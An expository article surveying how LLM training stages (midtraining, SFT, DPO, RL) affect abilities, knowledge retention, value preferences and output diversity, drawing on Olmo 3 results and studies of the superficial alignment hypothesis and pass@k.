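The final run that produces a released model is a small part of what a company spends. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs, including pre-training and post-training, with total spending on computing for research and development. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their totals when they went public in January 2026.

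| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares have wide margins of error, because Denain and Wu estimated the operations in several runs, the efficiency of the chips and the price per hour. Much of MiniMax's higher figure depends on a single video model, and without its family of video models the share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

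If only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went on final runs, then pre-training runs for released models can't have taken close to the 67% of its computing that SemiAnalysis estimates for pre-training. The two estimates are consistent only if SemiAnalysis counts experiments under the stage they were meant to improve. Its 55% for post-training and RL would then include many trial runs, similar to Ai2's sweeps but on a far larger scale.

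Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it. The saving is easier to see with Olmo 3, because another developer could use Ai2's published recipe to repeat the training without the experiments on smaller models or most of the sweeps.

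## Which abilities and behaviours does each stage change?

The amount of compute a stage uses is a poor predictor of its effect. Midtraining Olmo 3 32B took at most 4% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, but it raised the model's average score on mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7. Ettinger and colleagues tested the model after every stage, so their results show which stages improved each ability and which made it worse.

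### One model from start to finish

The table follows Olmo 3 32B up to its Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering. MATH and AIME contain competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and PopQA contains questions with short factual answers. IFEval and IFBench test whether a response follows precise instructions. In AlpacaEval, another language model compares answers. All scores are percentages.

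| Test | Pre-training | Midtraining | Long documents | SFT | DPO | RL | RL, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 26.7 | 46.9 | 42.9 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | – | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Code, average of several tests | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 | – | – | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | – | – | – | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 71.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
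| PopQA | – | – | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| IFEval | – | – | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | – | – | – | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | – | – | – | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | – | – | – | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Scores in the first three columns are not comparable with those in the last four, even on the same test, because the test conditions differ. On MATH, the base model is given four worked examples and can write up to 1,024 tokens, while the later versions get no examples and can write up to 32,768. On MMLU, the base model is given five examples and only has to pick an option, while the later versions can reason first. The jump from 42.9 to 95.6 on MATH therefore combines the effect of SFT with the change in test conditions.

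Formatting alone can greatly change a score. In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues left the chat template's special tokens in some midtraining data. The resulting model scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained without those tokens scored 49. The first model had started putting the tokens in its answers, and the scoring program couldn't read most of those answers.

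Scores also vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on MMLU and PopQA, 0.9 on IFEval and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. A one-point change is therefore meaningful on the first two tests but could easily be noise on the other two.

### Midtraining mostly improves mathematics and code

Midtraining raised the mathematics average by 21 points and the code average by 10, but MMLU by only 5. The older OLMo 2 32B shows a similar pattern, with gains of 21 points in mathematics, 5 in code and 3 on MMLU. Both midtraining mixes were rich in mathematics, so the larger gains there are roughly what one would expect.

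Some sources of text improve one ability but weaken another. In small trials, flashcard questions made from Reddit posts raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered MATH from 6.1 to 4.5. Synthetic reasoning examples raised MATH from 6.3 to 13.6 but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Adding instructions and written reasoning from many subjects improved all six groups of tests, by 5.6 points in mathematics and by 1 to 3 points in the others.

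In the long-document stage, the 32B model lost some of its new ability in mathematics, where its average fell from 69.7 to 61.4. Its code and knowledge scores hardly changed. Ettinger and colleagues had limited the drop by filling about two thirds of the mix with shorter midtraining text. In an early trial where long documents made up two thirds of the mix, scores on a set of ordinary tests fell by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 when they made up about one third.

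### What DPO and RL changed in four models

Ai2 put four models through SFT, DPO and RL, with a Think and an Instruct version at each of two sizes. Comparing the four helps separate a stage's usual effects from accidents of one run. Each cell gives the change in points from DPO, followed by the change from RL. For Think 32B, the RL figure leaves out the later extension.

| Test | Think 32B | Think 7B | Instruct 32B | Instruct 7B |
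|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +4.5, +1.8 | +5.1, +1.9 | +15.1, +34.6 | +13.2, +12.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | +6.1, +1.6 | +7.3, +0.1 | +14.2, +5.1 | −1.2, +10.7 |
| MMLU | −0.1, +0.2 | −0.1, +3.0 | +2.9, −1.0 | +2.0, 0.0 |
| PopQA | +3.9, −5.1 | +3.9, −1.0 | +4.8, −3.5 | +4.2, −6.6 |
| IFEval | −3.3, +8.4 | −2.0, +12.3 | −0.4, +1.5 | +0.3, +3.6 |
| AlpacaEval | +9.5, −4.4 | +6.7, +1.5 | +27.5, −9.9 | +21.5, −2.4 |

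DPO raised chat scores in all four models, and RL then lowered them in three. DPO did not improve any model's score on IFEval, which tests precise instructions, but RL raised it in all four. Part of this gain comes from the RL data, because its prompts included the same kinds of instruction as IFEval and a program rewarded the model for following them. The published IFEval score for Think 32B after DPO is 80.6 in one place and 82.3 in another, so DPO may have lowered that model's score by less than the table suggests.

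PopQA scores follow the most regular pattern, rising by about 4 points with DPO and falling again with RL. The scorer looks for the expected answer within the response, so scores could rise or fall with the length of the answer or the number of candidates it mentions, without the model learning or forgetting facts.

DPO and RL both improved mathematics, but much more in Instruct 32B than in Think 32B. Together they added about 50 points to the Instruct model's AIME score and only 6 to the Think model's. SFT had already taught the Think model to reason at length, so it had much less to gain. How much a stage improves an ability therefore depends partly on what earlier stages did.

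Some of what a model inherits from earlier training stages isn't visible in its final behaviour. Ai2 trained the Instruct models from the Think models' SFT weights, but the Instruct models don't produce the Think models' long reasoning. In a trial at 7 billion weights, starting from the Think SFT weights raised the average score after Instruct SFT from 44.5 to 47.8.

Another 7B experiment tested whether DPO still matters when RL follows it. The average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and RL, and 74.1 after all three. DPO added 2.6 points without RL and 2.2 points with it, so RL's gain mostly added to DPO's. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

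Safety scores were less regular. After SFT, Instruct 32B scored 92.1 and Think 32B scored 64.8. DeepSeek R1 wrote the Think model's safety examples, and a 32B model distilled from R1 scored 63.6 on the same test, so the choice of teacher may explain Think's low score. Think 32B's score later rose from 68.8 to 83.6 during the RL extension. The RL data covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. It had no safety category, though some chat prompts may have involved safety.

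### Learning new facts can damage old ones

SFT can teach a model new facts, but this can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models on facts the models did not already know. As the models learned these facts, they began to get wrong some questions they had previously answered correctly. Studies of this effect call such errors hallucinations, though the term usually covers any made-up statement.

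Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They first asked each model simple questions, such as what a country's capital is, repeating each question with several sets of examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right, and dropped facts the model got right only some of the time. They then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts that were not in the training data.

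For the first epoch or two, the model mainly learned to answer in the right format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Then it began to memorise the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. This drop did not occur when the training data contained only known facts.

The researchers also tried training only part of the network. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part that processes each position separately and seems to store much of the model's knowledge.

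| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, but no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept nearly all of the old ones. A developer who only wants to teach a style of answering could therefore freeze the feed-forward weights.

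For developers who do want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues tested a form of self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy as the teacher, and continued with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)\big)$$

$z$ and $z_{\text{teacher}}$ are the logits of the two models. The KL term, averaged over the tokens in the batch, penalises changes in the model's predictions. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.5, which doubles the logits and makes both distributions more peaked. Unlike the SDFT method in the experiments on forgetting, this method uses fixed training text rather than text the model writes.

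The model learned almost as many new facts as before, within 1.5 points, and held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak. Methods that restrict the weights instead, including stronger weight decay and LoRA, left accuracy between 78% and 84%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting follows changes in a model's predictions more closely than changes in its weights.

Learning new facts during SFT can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. Kaplan and colleagues favour the explanation that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. They tested this with invented facts. After learning that "Bergadena", a made-up name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes in place of names, there was almost no damage, even with a million new facts. The codes should also have done harm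 if SFT were teaching the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, or if the network were running out of room.

Ordinary instruction data did less damage. After standard SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy was 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the best that any run reached. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the start, and the model also did slightly better on AlpacaEval (52.3% against 50.5%). Half of the facts in the controlled experiment were new to the model, so the 15-point loss there is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

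### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Chu and colleagues (2025) claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises, a contrast that is often repeated. *Everything in Moderation* (Xu and Zheng, 2026) cites their work for the view that SFT mainly teaches format, while RL generalises from abilities the model already has.

Some of the Olmo 3 results fit this view. IFBench tests kinds of instruction that the RL data did not include, and Think 32B's score on it rose from 34.4 after DPO to 68.1 after the extended RL, so the model had evidently learned something broader than the training instructions. But RL doesn't always generalise so well. It raised Instruct 32B's score only from 36.3 to 39.7.

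RL can also make a model worse at tasks that the training does not reward. When Ettinger and colleagues used RL on precise instructions alone, IFEval scores rose while AlpacaEval scores fell. Adding other subjects, including chat scored by a language model, prevented the fall without reducing the gain on IFEval.

SFT can improve results on tests that look nothing like its data. Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 examples of following precise instructions. The IFEval score rose from 35.7 to 70.4, as expected, but MMLU also rose, from 52.4 to 64.1. The added examples are unlikely to have contained that much general knowledge. More probably, the model got better at giving answers in the form the test requires, which supports the idea that SFT teaches format.

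In the experiments on forgetting, how much the models forgot seemed to depend more on the source of the training text than on the choice between SFT and RL, which is another reason to doubt a sharp division.

### Can later stages fill gaps left by midtraining?

Xu and Zheng studied whether a poor choice of midtraining data does lasting harm. They midtrained Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 different mixes of five kinds of logic problem (ciphers, invented mathematical operations, formal logic, puzzles and counterfactual reasoning), with five runs for each mix. Then they gave every model extra SFT, with more examples of the kinds that were underrepresented in its midtraining mix.

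The SFT raised scores in 116 of 120 cases, by 4.3 points on average. But it closed none of the 240 gaps between pairs of subjects under a measure with a 5-point threshold, and only 30 under a measure based on ratios. Spreading the same amount of SFT evenly over the subjects gave almost the same result.

The fact that no gaps closed makes them look more permanent than they are. The subjects differ greatly in difficulty. Before any training, the model scored 83.6% on counterfactuals and 3.6% on puzzles, so many gaps would exist whatever the mix, and gains of about 4 points can't close gaps that large. Xu and Zheng calculate that the same gains, assigned to the subjects at random, would have closed only about 14 of the 240 gaps by the first measure.

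A second, more informative experiment in the same study compares models trained on two different mixes. One mix gave each subject 20%, while the other had 72% ciphers and nothing on operations or counterfactuals. Both models then had identical SFT.

| Subject | Uneven mix, before SFT | Even mix, before SFT | Uneven mix, after SFT | Even mix, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 38.1 | 51.1 | 70.0 | 69.6 |
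| Operations | 33.2 | 77.2 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| Formal logic | 54.5 | 59.3 | 53.2 | 66.0 |
| Counterfactuals | 45.6 | 81.2 | 85.6 | 81.6 |
| Puzzles | 11.6 | 12.5 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| Overall | 36.6 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 64.8 |

SFT erased an overall gap of nearly 20 points between the models. The model trained on the uneven mix even finished ahead on the two subjects that mix left out. Only formal logic still had a large gap after SFT, at 13 points, and this fell to 4 after a short round of RL.

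Training on the uneven mix also gave worse results on ciphers before SFT, even though that mix had far more text about them. Across all the mixes, results on each subject were best when it made up 10% to 40% of the data that the researchers varied.

Some mixes may still have lasting benefits. Xu and Zheng used their results to design a third mix, with most of its text on puzzles and counterfactuals. After SFT and RL, a model trained on this mix scored 69.6%, compared with 65.3% for one that had skipped midtraining. However, the advantage was only marginally significant, and they had designed the mix using scores on the same benchmark.

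### Which stage moves a model's values most?

Surveys are a simple way to start measuring values, which are harder to measure than logic. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice opinion questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by political party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. They rewrote each training question in 25 ways and varied the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100%.

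They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. If a model gives the first group's answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's answer to $n_2$, its agreement with the first group is

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group. If 70% of the training examples take one side and the agreement score is 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

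All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions the training covered. The effect was largest for SFT alone and the two paths ending in DPO, and smallest for the two paths ending in GRPO. The preferences also carried over, more weakly, to questions the training did not cover. Amplification was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

SFT was also the best at changing a preference that a model already had. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from no agreement with Democrats to almost complete agreement. A second round of SFT could bring all of them back to the midpoint of 0.5, using data in which each side had 40% to 60% of the examples. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they began, and it needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to move a strongly partisan model back to the middle. For some of the models,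 GRPO did not restore the balance with any mix of data.

GRPO probably struggles to undo a preference because a model with a strong preference may pick the same option every time, and a group of equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why GRPO amplifies imbalances less.

These results don't show that SFT always changes values the most. Developers usually use a much lower learning rate for DPO and RL than for SFT, and different settings could change the comparison. Survey answers are also a narrow measure of values. Still, developers have a reason to check the opinions in their SFT data, because later stages may preserve the values a model learns during SFT.

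A model's training history can matter even when its current answers don't reveal it. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of changing the models' answers, some applied during use and others that altered the weights. In all five tests, models that had leaned Republican since their first stage changed their answers less often than models that started neutral and came to lean Republican later. Preferences also passed from teacher to student through distillation on text with no opinion questions. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, the habit of giving in to objections passed on in a similar way.

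### Post-training makes output less varied

A base model can continue a prompt in many ways, while an assistant often gives much the same answer each time. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measures this with a branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens that a model treats as plausible. A common way to calculate such a number from the predicted probabilities is

$$B = \exp\Big(-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v\Big)$$

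The result is about 2.3 for "The sky is", where the three words have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. It would be 3 if all three words were equally likely and 1 if one were certain.

Yang finds that alignment sharply reduces the branching factor from the first tokens of a response. Models trained to reason in writing have an even lower branching factor. But the branching factor also falls in every model as it writes, because each token limits what can sensibly follow. When Yang replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again as the model continued, in both base and aligned models.

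Yang's comparison across model families is between base models and finished aligned ones, so it doesn't show how much each stage contributes to the narrowing. For OLMo 2, the aligned version is the one after DPO. The Olmo 3 results report SFT and DPO separately, and the 7B Think model's predictions were less varied after DPO than after SFT.

Less variety is a disadvantage in creative writing, where a user may want several different ideas. To address this, Yang uses both a base model and its aligned version, and a program chooses which of the two generates each token of the response. This gave a better balance of quality and variety than either model alone.

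In mathematics, narrower output did not mean fewer problems solved. When Ettinger and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model solved more problems at least once than the SFT model did.

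## Does post-training add abilities or bring out ones already there?

When a test score rises after post-training, the model may have gained an ability or become better at using one it already had. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with people. This is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is correct, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

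### A thousand examples, or only a prompt

To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens of text. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote or adapted the other 250. The questions were varied and the answers uniform in style. They used ordinary SFT and picked a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 updates.

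Crowd workers then compared the answers of the new model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. GPT-4 and Claude therefore won more than half of their comparisons with LIMA. The crowd workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA was less reliable on safety. Its training data had only 13 examples of handling harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

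In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked at which tokens alignment training changes. They had an aligned model write a response, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the aligned model's choice. With Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone or begin a refusal.

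Agreement on most tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. In a response of 200 tokens, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. The base model was also given the aligned model's preceding words at every position, so it only had to continue an answer already under way.

Lin and colleagues tested this more directly, without changing the base model's weights. They wrote a prompt with general instructions and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total, and put it before every question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the average ratings.

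| Model | Base model, question only | Base model, with the prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, two of the three models did better than their official tuned versions. The prompt also produced most of the safety behaviour. Llama 2 7B's safety rating was 1.57 with the question alone, 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight. But the open models were still weak at mathematics and programming, and Lin and colleagues accept that such subjects may need training.

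### Reasoning scores keep rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. The scores followed a power law, with the score proportional to $D^{1/b}$ for $D$ examples and some constant $b$. If $b$ were 5, for instance, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. No score can follow such a curve past 100%, but there was little sign of levelling off within the range they tested, whereas the scores should have levelled off early if a few examples were enough.

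They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set, which covers school mathematics. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24%. This weakens the earlier evidence, since both LIMA's results and the prompting results came from judges who compared or rated answers.

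Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This fits the hypothesis for style but not for reasoning.

Rising scores don't prove that the model is gaining new abilities, though. They also wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8 of the direct questions correctly. After training on reasoning examples that contained no facts from after the cutoff, it answered 32 correctly. Since the examples didn't contain the answers, the extra correct ones must have come from knowledge or guesswork already available to the base model.

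### How much information does a task need?

The original hypothesis doesn't specify how many examples count as few, or what score counts as having an ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make it testable by measuring the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

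$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{length}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The program's length does not include the size of the model. The hypothesis is that, with a pre-trained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best for each length. Some contained a prompt, some training examples, and others the small add-on weights of LoRA. A program's length included its script and stored data but not standard software libraries. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones and LoRA among the longest. Lin and colleagues' prompt and LIMA's examples can therefore be compared by program length.

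Each program uses the model to compress its text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so "grey", which has probability 0.245, takes 2.03 bits. This is the cross-entropy loss in different units. The length of a program that stores training examples is therefore roughly the sum of the losses on those examples as the model trains on them. At 2 bits per token, LIMA's dataset would take about 190 kilobytes.

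Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, mostly using checkpoints from before midtraining. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. Adapting Olmo 3 32B with a 545-byte program raised its score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. Longer programs brought no substantial further gain. Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French rose from 22.6 to 34.4 with a 499-byte program.

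Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval, the test of precise instructions. After post-training, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. They conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pre-training makes possible.

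These results support the hypothesis for scores of around 70%. They also answer part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, because a few hundred bytes can be enough for 72%, even if 95% needs far more. However, post-training raised the best GSM8K score the researchers could get from SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%. To reach even 58.4%, the pre-trained model needed a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. A program that long could replace the model completely, so this result provides little evidence about what pre-training had already supplied.

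The measured lengths are only upper limits, because a shorter program may exist than the one found. This method can therefore support the hypothesis more easily than refute it. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the change on those tests.

A small amount of information can also change behaviour a lot. In the dispatcher experiments, 164 contrary examples were enough to change which rule the model followed. By this measure, this change could count as superficial, but it would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the dispatcher.

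### Many attempts with the base model

RL raises the question more sharply, because the model writes the training text itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its starting model could not. They gave each model many attempts and measured pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

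$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 correct answers in 256 attempts, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is 69%.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

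Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models did better with few attempts, but their starting models matched or overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows one run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. MATH500 is an easier test.

| Stage of training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
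|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. This experiment doesn't fully support the claim by Yue and colleagues that base models consistently overtake RL models. They also compared six RL algorithms on the same data, and at 256 attempts all six beat the base model on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. RL seems to leave the range of solvable problems about the same early in training and to narrow it with longer training.

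On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In contrast, a Qwen model trained with SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts the models were given.

### What pass@k can and cannot settle

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of six such problems on AIME, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

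Success within a large number of attempts $k$ shows that a solution was within the model's reach, but failure shows only that it was rare. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a base model that never succeeds in a test may still be able to solve the problem. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof.

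This limits the evidence on the other side too. Some researchers report that models trained with RL can solve problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. The best-known example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). In RL with a fixed reference model, the KL penalty grows as the model changes and can stall training after a few hundred steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model.

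A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model may also fail to protect rare solutions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows in an idealised setting that a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement can also let good responses become very unlikely. The penalty pulls the model back strongly only after those responses have lost most of their probability. This fits an experiment by Yue and colleagues, in which adding a small KL penalty barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower.

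Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report gains at large $k$ from combining RL with SFT on a few solutions written by a stronger model. They gave five models of 7 to 8 billion weights 256 attempts each at every training problem. For each model, they then picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it usually failed to solve at all. They trained the model with SFT on the stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran a round of GRPO. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

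Cai and colleagues used the teacher because GRPO can't learn from problems that the model always fails. Their result shows that training that includes RL can extend what a model solves, but it doesn't show that the scores alone would have done so.

### RL before pre-training is finished

If RL can only strengthen abilities the model gained in pre-training, it should work poorly on a model that has seen little text. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) tested this by pre-training a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved checkpoints along the way and trained each one with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL.

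After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on early checkpoints failed to improve, and the 18% comes from those that succeeded. With 10 billion or more tokens of pre-training, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it used no written solutions.

RL applied directly to the base checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing others had reported comes from the earlier SFT, since the model had already seen solutions to the same questions.

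This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. The results more likely differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10% per attempt, its chance of solving the problem within 32 attempts rises from 28% to 97%. But the base model would have had a 92% chance of solving the same problem within 256 attempts.

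The text used in pre-training clearly affected how much RL improved the model. On the harder MATH problems, direct RL at first did worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to pre-training made the gain from RL much larger. Making the model four times as big raised its scores before and after RL, but had little effect on the gain. More varied examples also helped SFT. With about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32.

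### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that comparing SFT with RL is the wrong way to approach the question. They define elicitation as increasing the reliability of a behaviour the model could already produce, and creation as bringing a new behaviour within reach. Both SFT and RL can do either. Softmax gives almost every text some tiny probability, so they define "within reach" as what a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and search.

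Their argument uses the ideal solution from the derivation of DPO, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, this gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a correct answer starts out a thousandth as likely as a common wrong one, and its reward is higher by 1. After training with $\beta$ at 0.2, the correct answer is about a seventh as likely as the wrong one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is 22 times as likely as the wrong one. Training has only amplified an answer the model could already give, though a user would see a sudden new ability.

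Li and Liu put much of instruction following, formatting and style in the easiest category, where the base model already produces the behaviour and training makes it reliable. Harder tasks need a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling rarely completes. They argue that training for these tasks has to change how the model finds its answers, for example with search, tools or rewards for partial progress. If the model never produces the behaviour and no example shows it, there is no training signal for either SFT or RL.

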